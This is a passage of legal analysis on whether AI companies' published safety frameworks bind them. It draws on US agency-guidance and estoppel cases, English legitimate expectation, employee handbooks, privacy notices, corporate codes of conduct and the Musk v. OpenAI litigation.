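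Guidance can count as binding if an agency consistently follows it, even if the agency says it is free to depart from it. The Federal Communications Commission once published a schedule of fines and said it could depart from the schedule in particular cases. It had applied the schedule 300 times and claimed only eight departures. A court did not accept most of those eight as real exercises of discretion, and it set the schedule aside.

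A disclaimer's effect depends heavily on the text around it. In 2011 the EPA recommended limits on how much surface coal mining should raise the salinity of streams in Appalachia, measured by how well the water conducts electricity. The EPA stated repeatedly in the guidance that it was not binding, and told the judges that states were "free to ignore it". In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, accepted that the guidance was not binding. He contrasted it with the 1998 air pollution guidance, in which a single disclaimer followed pages of orders.

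A court may still review a document that the agency calls non-binding. In February 2025 the US Department of Education sent schools a letter about diversity programmes and discrimination law. The government insisted that the letter lacked the force of law. But according to a summary by the law firm HMBR, the federal district judge in Maryland who heard *American Federation of Teachers v. Department of Education* (2025) treated it as final action that a court could review.

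The tests can give different results. In 2000, Randolph gave weight to states' and companies' belief that they had to comply. Mining companies argued similarly in 2014 that nobody could realistically ignore the EPA's recommendations when it could block a permit. Kavanaugh replied that pressure to comply is not an order, though a company deciding whether to follow the guidance might not have seen much difference between the two. He treated the document's actual legal effect as the most important factor. There was also little evidence of how the EPA had used the mining guidance.

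### Why "will" was enough in one case and not in the other

The clearest conflict is over the word "will", which helped make the FDA's limit binding in 1987 but did not bind the Bureau of Land Management in 2004. The Supreme Court's 2004 decision did not overrule the D.C. Circuit's 1987 decision, because the two courts were answering different questions.

The plaintiffs in the aflatoxin case argued that the FDA's limit was binding and that the agency had therefore made a rule without letting the public comment. A court could fix that by striking down the limit and letting the FDA start again, without telling it what to do about corn. The Alliance, by contrast, wanted an order that would have committed staff and money to Factory Butte for years. Courts demand much clearer language before they compel action, because that power comes from mandamus, an older remedy they normally kept for precise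 duties that left an official no choice.

The agencies also used "will" for different purposes. The FDA was telling producers how it would treat their corn, and they could plan around that immediately, whereas the Bureau was describing its own future workload.

Anyone who wants a company to carry out its safety framework is in the same position as the Alliance. They could meet the 1987 test by showing that the text sounds mandatory, or even that the company treats it as mandatory, but that might not be enough to meet the 2004 test.

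### One framework sentence under all four tests

Suppose a company writes in its safety framework, "We will test every model we sell for hacking ability each quarter and withdraw it if the results warrant." On a separate page, it adds that the framework describes current intentions and creates no legal obligations.

The word "will" applies to both the testing and the withdrawal, which favours reading both as commitments, but the discretion test distinguishes them. The company can choose how to test a model but not whether to test it this quarter, and an outsider could check the dates. Withdrawal depends on what the results "warrant", which the company decides for itself, much as the Bureau would have decided whether to close Factory Butte.

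Suppose the company has tested every model on time for two years and requires a director to sign a written exception for any delay. Those exceptions would be evidence that the testing schedule is binding, as the FDA's exemptions were, because staff do not need permission to depart from an optional practice. If teams regularly skipped the tests before a busy launch and nobody objected, that would be evidence that the schedule is optional. There may be no record for withdrawal if no result has ever been bad enough to require it.

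Randolph would probably give the disclaimer little weight if the rest of the framework consisted of instructions that staff had to follow. It would count for more if the company repeated it throughout and described the tests as options. In a suit to force the company to act, even a single disclaimer could defeat the claim, because the claimant would need a clear indication of commitment and the company had written the opposite.

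A judge might therefore call the quarterly test binding under the 1987 approach but still refuse to order it under the 2004 one. The company could improve the claimant's chances by writing that it commits to the tests regardless of their cost or its release schedule. It could also rewrite the sentence as a restraint, such as "We will not sell a model that we have not tested in the past quarter." Scalia was much more willing to let courts stop an agency from violating its plan than to let them order the agency to carry it out, and OpenAI's "We won't deploy" is a restraint of this kind. But the Bureau's plans restrained it only because a statute required it to follow them, and no such statute applies to a voluntary framework.

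### Is the line too unclear?

Judges have complained for decades that the line between rules and policy statements is unclear. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit repeated an earlier description of it as "enshrouded in considerable smog". In 2014 Kavanaugh called the inquiry "quite difficult and confused", and thought that everyone concerned should be able to tell at once which kind of document they were reading. The uncertainty matters because the classification affects whether an agency must invite comments and when anyone can sue.

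Starr's test would remove much of it, and the Supreme Court has given that approach some indirect support. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the justices let the Indian Health Service end a programme for Indian children by memorandum, without inviting comments, even though the memorandum left staff unable to provide the service. The Congressional Research Service notes that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that any document binding in practice is a rule, although the justices may have meant the decision to cover only agencies' spending choices.

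A test that agencies could easily satisfy would leave some people unprotected. Companies may feel compelled to obey guidance that no court ever reviews. ACUS points out that promising companies lenient treatment can also effectively deprive the people a law is meant to protect of its protection. If the agency then brings no case, those people may have no later decision to challenge.

The usual objection to a strict test is that agencies would have to go through the full procedure for every firm statement, so they might issue fewer statements or make them too vague to be useful. Scalia made essentially this argument about the Bureau's plans. In the aflatoxin case, the D.C. Circuit tried to reassure agencies that they could still write guidelines for their staff, and that judges would treat these as binding only if the agency itself had.

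The worry is plausible, but these judges offered predictions and no evidence of how agencies had responded. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the effect of either approach on agencies' behaviour was unclear. The reassurance also gives agencies a reason to depart from their guidance, because guidance looks more like a rule when an agency follows it faithfully than when it makes frequent exceptions. A company worried about liability could likewise keep its safety promises a little less consistently.

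## Estoppel against governments, and legitimate expectation in English law

People rely on what officials tell them as well as on published rules and guidance. They can lose money or a home when the official is wrong or the agency changes its position. In the United States, they plead estoppel, but they almost always lose against the federal government. English courts have been more generous, through a separate doctrine called legitimate expectation.

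### What estoppel requires

Estoppel stops someone from going back on a statement that another person has acted on. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court set out its traditional elements. One party must make a definite statement and have reason to believe that another will rely on it. The other party must rely on it and end up worse off as a result. That reliance must also be reasonable, so estoppel doesn't protect anyone who knew or should have known that the statement was misleading.

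Traditional estoppel concerns statements of fact, and promissory estoppel extends it to promises between private parties. Estoppel usually supports a claim or defence that has some other basis. For example, a policyholder might sue on an insurance policy and use estoppel to stop the insurer from invoking an exclusion that its agent had said did not apply.

### Three claims against the US government

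Some farmers in Bonneville County, Idaho, tried roughly that in *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1947. They had applied to a government-owned corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the local committee acting as its agent that they were reseeding 400 of those acres on winter wheat land. The committee said the whole crop qualified, and the corporation accepted the application. In July 1945 a drought destroyed most of the wheat. The corporation refused to pay, because regulations it had published in the Federal Register that February did not cover reseeded wheat.

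An Idaho jury awarded the farmers compensation for their loss on all 460 acres. The state's supreme court upheld the award, reasoning that the agent's knowledge would have bound a private insurer. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Felix Frankfurter accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the committee and assumed they could have recovered from a private company. But he held that the corporation's terms bound even farmers who had never seen them, because Congress had let it set those terms by regulation. Robert Jackson dissented, arguing that farmers could not be expected to keep up with the Federal Register.

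The claimant in *Heckler* had a weaker case. Community Health Services, a nonprofit that provided home health care, received a federal job-training grant that paid some of its staff. It asked Travelers, the insurer that handled its Medicare payments, whether it could also claim those wages from Medicare. A Travelers manager said it could, because the grant was "seed money". The nonprofit claimed $71,480 over three years, and its annual budget grew from about $200,000 to about $900,000. Travelers should have referred the question to the government department in charge. When it finally did so in 1977, the department said no, and Travelers demanded the money back.

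All nine justices agreed that the claim would have failed even against a private party. John Paul Stevens wrote that the nonprofit knew the question was doubtful and knew that Travelers only passed on information and could not settle policy. The nonprofit had never asked for the question to go to the department, and it had relied on spoken advice. Stevens thought it mattered that the advice was spoken, because putting advice in writing makes an adviser reflect and lets others check it.

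The nonprofit also failed to prove harm. It had to show that repayment would leave it "significantly worse off" than if it had never received the money. Repayment might force it to cut services or even go bankrupt, but it would lose only money it should never have received. A review board had already ruled that the government could not recover the $7,694 paid for 1975, but it did so because Travelers had missed a three-year deadline for written notice, not because of the advice.

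Charles Richmond had acted much more carefully. He had retired as a Navy welder because of poor eyesight, and he drove a school bus part-time while drawing a disability pension. He could keep the pension if he earned less than 80 percent of the current pay for his old job. In 1986 he had a chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist about the limit. The specialist told him he would lose the pension only if he exceeded the limit two years running, and gave him an official form stating the same rule. But Congress had reduced the period to one year in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986 and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

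In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Richmond by seven votes to two. Justice Anthony Kennedy was willing to assume that fairness favoured him, but relied on the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law. Kennedy reasoned that if an official's mistake could override that rule, officials who disliked a limit on benefits could tell people that it did not apply. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument "nothing but a red herring". In his view, Congress had already provided money for federal pensions, and the dispute was about the rules for paying it out.

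Kennedy noted that the justices had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government they had reviewed. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote in an archived entry, *Civil Resource Manual 209. Estoppel*, that no Supreme Court decision had held that estoppel applied to the government in any circumstance. The nearest to an exception is a 1973 ruling that let a company defend itself against criminal charges by arguing that the government had led it to believe its conduct was legal. The justices later disagreed about whether that was estoppel.

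Congress can still help people who relied on bad advice. In 1989 it changed the law for people in Ann Hansen's position, so that someone who fails to apply for a Social Security benefit because of an official's mistake can count as having applied on time.

### Which of these reasons a company could use

A company cannot rely on the arguments about public money and the powers of Congress, or treat everyone as knowing its rules just because it has published them. The majority in the wheat case assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay.

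Kennedy also predicted that holding the government to its employees' statements would produce "not more reliable advice, but less advice", and that people who could not afford a lawyer would lose the most. Companies make similar predictions about their own publications. A private insurer could also stop its agents from answering questions, yet the justices assumed that the agent's answer would bind the insurer.

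The reasoning in *Heckler* is much more useful to a company, because a private defendant can also argue that nobody should have relied on the statement, that nobody is worse off for relying on it, or that the speaker had no authority to speak for the company. Stevens noted that an agent's words bind an organisation only if it gave the agent that authority or appeared to.

### A home for life

Pamela Coughlan had lived in hospital for many years after a road accident in 1971 left her severely disabled. In 1993 the local health authority wanted to close the hospital, and she and seven other patients agreed to move to Mardon House, a purpose-built home in Exeter. *Legitimate Expectation* (2001), a commentary on the case, stresses that she agreed because she was promised that Mardon House would be her "home for life". Five years later the authority decided to close it too, citing financial reasons.

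The English Court of Appeal ruled in 1999 that the closure was unlawful. According to the summary in Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*, the authority had not fully taken the promise into account or shown that a public interest overrode it. The main difference from American estoppel is that the English court was willing to hold a public body to its promise and examined whether the body's reason for breaking it was good enough.

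Coughlan won the right to keep her National Health Service nursing care, and the authority had to pay her legal costs. The Independent reported that she had put her life savings into the case, and that most of the money came from the £70,000 in damages she had received for the accident.

An authority can break the same promise if it has better reasons. Katie Collins, who had learning difficulties, had lived in a specially adapted unit since 1990 when her health authority decided to meet her needs in the community instead. She relied on Coughlan's case and lost, as Community Care reported in *Woman loses plea for 'home for life'*. A similar claim failed in a ruling on BAILII, an online archive of judgments. Coughlan's authority had mainly wanted to save money, but this one had considered its promise and concluded that the move would benefit the resident, and the judge did not regard this as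 an unfair abuse of power.

### Policies the claimant never relied on

Coughlan could probably have satisfied the traditional elements of reliance and harm, since she had given up one home because of the promise and was about to lose another. In two later cases the UK Supreme Court ruled for people who had not relied on anything.

Since at least 1991, the Home Office's published policy had been to presume that foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and faced deportation would be released while they waited. In April 2006, after bad publicity, the Home Office secretly switched to a near-total ban on releasing them, but it left the old policy published until September 2008. Walumba Lumba, from the Democratic Republic of Congo, was due for release in June 2006 but was detained for almost 56 months. Kadian Mighty, from Jamaica, was detained for about two years.

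In *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that a secret Home Office policy was unlawful and, by six votes to three, that the government was liable for false imprisonment. The Home Office could have a policy setting out what it would normally do, but it could not follow an unpublished policy that contradicted what it had told the public. An AI company that followed a secret policy contradicting its public statements would be more likely to face a claim for deception.

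Each man received £1. The majority thought they had lost nothing, because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them under the published policy too. Three justices wanted to award more, to mark the seriousness of what had happened. The men could win without proving any loss because English law treats unlawful detention as a wrong in itself, but it does not treat breaking a voluntary safety framework that way.

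Four years later the court ruled for Mandalia, a student from India who had not known about the policy he later relied on in his case. In February 2012 he applied to extend his visa. The immigration rules required him to show that he had held at least £5,400 for 28 consecutive days. The bank statement he sent covered only 22 days, during which his balance never fell below £11,000. The UK Border Agency refused the application without asking about the other six days.

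Under the agency's own instruction, issued in 2011, caseworkers were to ask for missing evidence if it would lead to approval. One example was a bank statement "missing from a series". If they were unsure whether the evidence existed, they were to give the applicant the benefit of the doubt. Mandalia's statement was numbered 64, so earlier ones obviously existed. He learned of the instruction only after the refusal, when he took specialist advice.

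In *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), the UK Supreme Court unanimously found the refusal unlawful. Lord Wilson admitted that it was a strain to speak of Mandalia's "expectation" when he had not known about the policy. He relied instead on a related principle from a 2005 case, that a public authority must honour its promise or practice "unless there is good reason not to do so". The judge in that case had based the principle on good administration, which requires public bodies to deal straightforwardly and consistently with people. A person can therefore insist that an authority deciding their case apply its own lawful policy, even if they have not read it.

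The government offered no good reason for ignoring the instruction. It argued that a statement could be missing from a series only if the applicant had supplied the ones on either side. Lord Wilson thought this pedantic, and wrong because statements 62, 63 and 64 plainly formed a series. He added that judges should decide what a policy means without deferring to the government's reading. Mandalia won a fresh decision on his application, with a chance to send in more evidence, but the court did not order the agency to grant him a visa.

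Mandalia's case closely resembles Ann Hansen's. In both, an official failed to follow staff instructions that would have helped the applicant, but Hansen lost and Mandalia won. The countries' doctrines explain part of the difference, and what each applicant wanted explains some of the rest. Hansen wanted benefits for months in which she had not met a binding legal requirement, whereas Mandalia only wanted the agency to use a discretion it already had. The English principle covers only policies that are "a lawful exercise of the discretion conferred by the statute". Richmond might well have lost in England too, since the statute itself denied him the money.

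### Who could say they relied on a safety framework

An AI company's safety framework is in some respects a stronger basis for estoppel than the advice from Travelers. It is in writing, and Anthropic's board approves the RSP, so Anthropic could hardly dismiss the text as one employee's mistake. Some sentences are also definite enough, such as OpenAI's statement that every covered model "undergoes" its automated tests. But Anthropic's promise to delay development "as needed" concerns future conduct, which traditional estoppel does not normally cover.

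It is harder to say whether relying on a framework would be reasonable. OpenAI wants the public to trust that it will follow its framework, but both it and Anthropic reserve the right to revise what they publish, so a reader who assumed that a safeguard would stay in place for years would have ignored a clear warning. It would be more reasonable to rely on a company's account of its practices at the time, because the right to change a practice does not excuse describing it inaccurately.

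Most people's claims would fail because they did nothing differently. Coughlan received assurances about her own home, and the wheat farmers about their own crop, and they made decisions because of them. Companies address safety frameworks to everyone, but few people read them, so few can have changed their plans because of them. Alfredo Caceres similarly lost partly because the tax agency's breach of its manual had not affected his behaviour.

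Reading the framework carefully would not help an ordinary person much, because they can do little to avoid the risk. If criminals might use a model to attack hospital computers, cancelling a subscription to it does not make anyone's hospital safer. A person could move their savings after reading a misleading statement about a bank, but someone worried about a new biological weapon has no similar option.

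Loss would also be hard to prove. In *Heckler*, the Court compared the claimant's position with what it would have been without the benefit that came from the bad advice. For a safety framework, the natural comparison is with a world in which the company never gave the assurance. A member of the public would probably have faced the same danger in that world, and perhaps a greater one. The danger comes from the model, or from a safeguard the company failed to apply, not from anyone's belief in the document.

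This remains true after a disaster. A patient injured because hackers used a model to shut down a hospital would have suffered a serious loss and might have a claim in negligence. But to rely on estoppel, the patient would still have to identify something they did, or chose not to do, because of the framework. Before a disaster, the loss is harder to identify. Suppose skipping a promised test raised the yearly chance of a major attack from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. Everyone whom such an attack could reach would be slightly less safe, but nobody could point to money or a right that they had lost.

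A promise about everyone's safety is harder to enforce than one about eight people's accommodation, which might seem perverse. The public may also rely on safety frameworks collectively. Legislators might put off a strict law because companies have promised to restrain themselves, and voters might accept the delay. That could be these documents' most important effect, but it gives no individual a claim in estoppel. A citizen would have to prove that the law would otherwise have passed and would have prevented a particular injury. Legislators who feel misled can still pass the law.

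The English principle avoids the reliance problem, but it would not help here even if courts extended it to companies. Mandalia was entitled to have his application decided under the agency's policy, whereas a company does not decide any individual's case when it launches a model.

Customers and employees could make a better argument. A hospital might choose one company's model over a cheaper rival because the system card reported certain security tests, then have to replace it after learning that the tests never took place. The hospital could identify the statement it relied on, the decision it made and the resulting cost. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of a company's safety pledge could at least show the difference in salary. Both would need evidence from the time, such as emails or meeting notes, that the document had influenced their choice. Both would also probably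 have signed contracts with the company, and the company's lawyers would first check those contracts for terms limiting what it had promised.

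## Company handbooks, privacy notices and codes of conduct in court

Employees and customers have sued companies over published policies for decades, and their cases show how contracts and company disclaimers affect the outcome. Employees have sometimes won by arguing that a staff handbook was part of their contract. Customers who made the same argument about privacy notices mostly lost, although regulators have enforced similar notices under laws against deception. Results have been most mixed for codes of conduct, which often describe hopes as well as practices.

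### A promise of job security

Richard Woolley joined the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in New Jersey in 1969 as head of an engineering section. He had no written contract, but he received and read the personnel manual a few weeks after starting. In it, the company wrote that its policy was to retain employees who "perform their duties efficiently and effectively", as far as its needs allowed. It also listed steps for managers to consider before dismissing anyone for poor work, such as explaining the problem specifically and allowing time to fix it. In April 1978 Woolley submitted a report on piping problems in a company building. A month later his supervisors told him that a senior manager had lost confidence in him and asked him to resign. He refused, and the company fired him in July.

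Most American employment is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason unless a statute or contract forbids it. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc* (1985), two lower courts held that the company's employee manual was not a contract, but all seven justices of the New Jersey Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice Robert Wilentz reasoned that a jury could treat the manual as an offer, which staff accepted by continuing to work. Because they were free to leave, their staying also gave the company something in exchange. Lawyers call this a unilateral contract, because only one side makes a promise. The court presumed that Woolley had relied on the manual, so he did not have to prove that he had stayed because of it.

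Hoffmann-La Roche argued that the manual only expressed its "philosophy", and that the company's power to change the manual showed it was not binding. Wilentz answered that when superiors call something company policy, employees know "they mean business", and that a company might keep updating a document because it was important.

The court sent the case back for trial. It ruled that the job security terms would bind the company unless the company had prominently said otherwise elsewhere in the manual or there was similar proof that it had not meant to be bound. If the terms did bind the company, it could no longer try to prove that it had a good reason to fire Woolley, because it had skipped the steps designed to save his job, and he had since died and could not answer. His damages would start with the difference between what he would have earned there and what he actually earned.

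Wilentz acknowledged that most courts in other states had refused to enforce such manuals. He also relied heavily on the importance of job security, writing that without it every other benefit of a job is vulnerable. The decision therefore gives weaker support for enforcing company policies on other subjects.

### Ending the promise

In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell promised its managers to retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared. It said it would keep this policy "so long as there is no change that will materially affect" its business plan. In an accompanying explanation, it said this condition referred to a serious financial situation and was not meant as an "easy out". In October 1991 it announced that it would end the policy the following April because it wanted more flexibility to compete.

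Sixty former managers sued, but 52 had signed away their claims. Against the other eight, Pacific Bell argued only that it could end the policy even if the condition had not been met. A federal appeals court asked California's highest court whether that was right.

In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that an employer may end an open-ended policy even if the condition it set for ending the policy has not occurred. Justice Ming Chin wrote that the employer may do so after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and leaves alone benefits that employees have already earned, such as pensions. Pacific Bell had told its managers that it would keep the policy unless there was a material change to its business plan. The court found that this condition did not give the policy a fixed duration, because such a change could not be reasonably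 measured. It also found that the managers had accepted the new terms by continuing to work, just as they had accepted the old ones.

Chief Justice Ronald George objected that Pacific Bell had repeatedly conceded that the condition had not occurred. This is a strong objection, since the company could hardly have known that if nobody could tell when the condition was met. He thought that under the majority's ruling, an employer would have to keep its promise only as long as it wanted to.

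The majority held that the policy bound Pacific Bell while it was in force. The managers had argued that a promise the company could cancel was illusory. Chin replied that a power to cancel does not make a promise illusory if limits such as fairness and reasonable notice apply to that power. An AI company's right to revise its safety framework would therefore not automatically defeat a contract claim in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. The claimant would still need to show that the framework had become part of a contract.

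*Asmus* is less encouraging for anyone trying to hold a company to a conditional promise over many years. Anthropic's commitment to delay development depends partly on "clear evidence" about its competitors, which may be no easier to measure than a change to Pacific Bell's business plan. Pacific Bell gave its managers more than five months' notice, whereas Anthropic only has to publish a changed policy by the day it takes effect.

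### Why employees can enforce what outsiders cannot

Companies publish job security policies partly to keep their staff, so Woolley and the Pacific Bell managers gave their employers something in return for the promise by staying. Each of them can also point to a promise about their own job and calculate the lost wages. Someone who reads a safety framework on a company's website gives the company nothing in return.

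Even an AI company's employees could probably enforce very little of its safety framework this way, because most of it concerns models rather than terms of employment. Anthropic's staff would have a better chance of enforcing its promise to protect those who report suspected breaches of the RSP. An engineer dismissed for making such a report would be in a position fairly close to Woolley's, but the employment contract might still defeat the claim. Knapp Petersen & Clarke's *California Supreme Court Bolsters At-Will Employment* (2001) describes another California decision from 2000, *Guz v. Bechtel National*, which made such claims difficult where the handbook expressly says employment is at will.

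Promissory estoppel is available to people who made no bargain. In California, the claimant has to prove four things:

- The company made a clear and unambiguous promise.
- The claimant relied on it.
- That reliance was reasonable, and the company could have foreseen it.
- The claimant suffered a loss as a result.

A court may also limit the remedy to what fairness requires. A hospital that relied on a developer's promise of quarterly security tests might recover the cost of switching to another model but not get an order requiring the developer to run the tests. Unlike Woolley, the hospital would have to prove that it relied on the promise.

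### Northwest's passengers

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Northwest Airlines gave NASA three months of passenger records for research on airline security. The records included names, addresses and credit card numbers, and Northwest did not tell the passengers. Its *nwa.com Reservations, CyberSavers, and WorldPerks Award Travel Reservations Privacy Policy*, which customers who booked online could read, stated that customers controlled the use of the information they gave the airline and that the airline did not sell their names or other private details to outsiders.

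Passengers sued in several states. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (2004), Chief Judge Daniel Hovland of the U.S. District Court for the District of North Dakota rejected the passengers' contract claim for three reasons. Broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts, the passengers did not allege that they had read the statement at issue, and they had not identified any loss that contract law would compensate. The ruling carries less weight because the passengers had stopped defending the contract claim, so Hovland heard only the airline's side of it. But a federal court in Minnesota had already reached the same result, according to a summary by Internet Library, a legal website.

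Other judges have been more willing to treat a privacy notice as a contract. JetBlue had told customers that it would not disclose their personal information to third parties, but then disclosed it. Goldman points out in *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim?* that the judge assumed the notice was a contract even though no customer claimed to have read it. Goldman agrees that reading it should not matter, since people are routinely bound by contracts they have not read. JetBlue's customers still lost because they could not show a financial loss.

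Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted the courts to "focus on what Northwest said it would do" instead of what passengers had read, Out-Law News reported. Deception law comes much closer to that approach.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about Northwest to the U.S. Department of Transportation, which polices deception by airlines. In its *Order Dismissing Complaint* (2004), the department agreed that deception law, as well as contract law, can bind an airline to what it tells customers, but it rejected the complaint. Northwest had promised not to "sell" the records, and it had given them to NASA for free. The law already required airlines to show their records to some government agencies, so the department would not read the notice as a promise to keep them from the government altogether. It also found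 no evidence that customers had understood the notice that way or that anyone had suffered harm.

The department read the notice very literally. Passengers who were told that they controlled the use of their information might reasonably have expected Northwest to ask before handing it over. The case shows that even when deception law removes the need for a contract, a complainant can still get little if an official reads the wording narrowly or sees no harm worth pursuing.

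### GeoCities and Gateway Learning

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has been more willing to act on privacy notices. It enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its first internet privacy case, settled in 1998 and made final the next year, was against GeoCities, a website where people built their own pages. GeoCities asked new members for optional details such as income, education and marital status, and said it would not release them without permission. The FTC alleged that GeoCities had passed these details to outside companies, which used them to target advertising. In the settlement, GeoCities agreed to post a clear privacy notice and not to misrepresent how it used personal information.

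The FTC did not have to show that GeoCities had a contract with its members. Under its policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that any particular member read or relied on the statement. This makes sense for an agency whose job is to stop misleading claims, ideally before many people have acted on them. A contract claimant, by contrast, wants compensation for a private loss and has to prove that loss.

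Materiality partly serves the same purpose as reliance in a private claim. A false statement that no reasonable customer would care about is not legally deceptive, even if it is easy to disprove. An AI company might argue that ordinary users do not choose a chatbot based on its biological weapons tests. That argument would be much weaker if the company had advertised those tests, or if the customer were a hospital or government office that had asked about them.

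Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading courses, promised in its privacy notice not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting that information, including the age ranges and sex of customers' children, to marketers. In June it rewrote the notice to let it do this and applied the new version to people who had given their details under the old one.

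The FTC treated the rentals before June as deception, because Gateway had said it did not rent out customers' information. It also called it unfair to apply the revised notice to information Gateway had already collected. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A new customer could read the revised notice and shop elsewhere, but earlier customers had already handed over their details. In a 2004 settlement, Gateway agreed to get those customers' consent before sharing their old information and to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

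This is close to the rule in *Asmus*, where the employer could end its policy for the future but could not take away benefits staff had already earned. An AI company would come closest to taking away earned benefits if it advertised a safeguard to sell a year's access and then removed the safeguard halfway through. Announcing weaker tests for next year's models would be much harder to challenge in court, because nobody has yet paid for those models or given anything up for them.

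Both companies settled, so no judge tested the FTC's reasoning. The FTC also chooses which cases to bring, and a person who thinks a company has deceived the public cannot make the agency act. People who sue under state consumer laws often do have to show that they relied on the statement and lost something.

### Codes of conduct

Wal-Mart put a code of conduct into its contracts with foreign suppliers, requiring them to follow local labour laws and industry standards. Workers at factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua said their employers routinely broke the code. They sued Wal-Mart because it had written that it "will undertake affirmative measures", such as inspecting factories, to implement and monitor the standards. They alleged that only 8 percent of its audits in 2004 were unannounced and that employers often coached workers on what to tell the auditors.

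The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the claim in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009). It read the contract as giving Wal-Mart a right to inspect the factories, but not a duty. The suppliers had made promises to Wal-Mart, but Wal-Mart had not promised them inspections, so their workers had no such promise to enforce. The word "will" did not create a duty to inspect, just as it had not bound the Bureau of Land Management to its monitoring plan. An AI company that says it will have outside experts test its models could similarly argue that it was only describing its right to do so.

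A pension fund that held Hewlett-Packard shares made a different argument, alleging that the company had misled investors about its ethics. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly promoted the company's ethics code. He resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had broken it, including by filing inaccurate expense reports, and the share price fell.

In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit rejected a securities fraud claim based on the company's code of conduct. It called such codes "inherently aspirational" because they describe how people should behave, not how everyone does behave. Securities rules also required HP to disclose its code, so the court did not think that publishing it would have influenced a reasonable investor. If such codes could support fraud claims, almost any misconduct by an executive could become securities fraud.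 The claim might have been stronger if HP had stated that its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was complying with the code.

The environmental group Earth Island Institute had more success against Coca-Cola. It sued in Washington, D.C., in 2021, alleging that the company presented itself as environmentally responsible while producing enormous amounts of plastic waste. Some of Coca-Cola's statements were general, and others set targets, such as making all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and using at least 50 percent recycled material in it by 2030. Earth Island said the company had missed similar targets before and was not doing enough to meet these. A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the statements were aspirational.

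In *Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola* (2024), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, the city's highest local court, let the case continue. It held that a company can mislead consumers by stating an aim it has no real plan to pursue, and that several statements can together create a misleading impression even if none would alone. It did not decide whether Coca-Cola had misled anyone. The city's consumer law is also unusually favorable to claimants, because it allows some nonprofits to sue on consumers' behalf and bans misleading statements whether or not they deceived or harmed anyone.

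### Where puffery ends

The Hewlett-Packard decision excuses aspirational language and the Coca-Cola decision does not, but the cases involved different laws and audiences. Hewlett-Packard was telling its staff how to behave, while Coca-Cola was telling shoppers what it was trying to achieve. The plaintiffs also alleged different kinds of falsehood. The pension fund treated a rule about how executives should behave as a report that Hurd was obeying it. Earth Island alleged that Coca-Cola was not making the effort it had described.

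A workable test for puffery is whether someone with full access to the company's records on the day of publication could have shown the statement, or something it clearly implied, to be false. "We act with integrity" would usually count as puffery, because people could study the records and still disagree. "We inspected this factory in March" would not, since the records could disprove it. An aim, such as a target for 2030, falls in between. The records cannot show whether the company will meet it, but they may show that nobody has a budget or a plan for it, or that managers have privately abandoned it.

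Anthropic's statement about critical-severity jailbreaks and OpenAI's statement that every covered model undergoes its automated tests can both clearly be checked. A target date in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is not false just because the company misses it. The date could be misleading if the staff responsible had already stopped working on the goal, though Anthropic's warning that such targets are "not hard commitments" would make that harder to argue.

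The test is only a rough guide. The Department of Transportation had clear evidence of what Northwest did with its passengers' records, and the dispute was about what the airline had told the passengers. Courts may also disagree about how much a stated aim implies, and few have gone as far as the one in Washington.

### How Musk's case against OpenAI ended

Elon Musk's lawsuit gave a court the chance to decide whether OpenAI's early promises about its mission were binding. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had broken their promises by turning it into a profit-making business.

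In *Musk v. OpenAI* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Elon Musk's claim that emails between the founders formed an express contract. She let him argue that the founders' conduct had created an implied contract, although she had earlier said it was a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made binding promises. She also let a fraud claim continue, describing the alleged promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit as "actionable non-puffery".

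Musk's false advertising claim failed because he had not relied on OpenAI's public statements. He had agreed to fund the project in June 2015, six months before OpenAI announced on its website that it would work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and he had helped write that announcement.

The judge then required Musk to choose between some of his claims. In October 2025 he dropped the implied contract claim and kept the one for unjust enrichment, the claim that a defendant has unfairly kept a benefit. In *Musk v. Altman* (2026), she refused to end the case against OpenAI before trial. The evidence included a private note from 2017 by Greg Brockman, a co-founder, about telling Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A "b-corp" is a profit-making company with a social purpose. Notes like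 this can matter more than the wording of a promise, because they may show what its author intended at the time.

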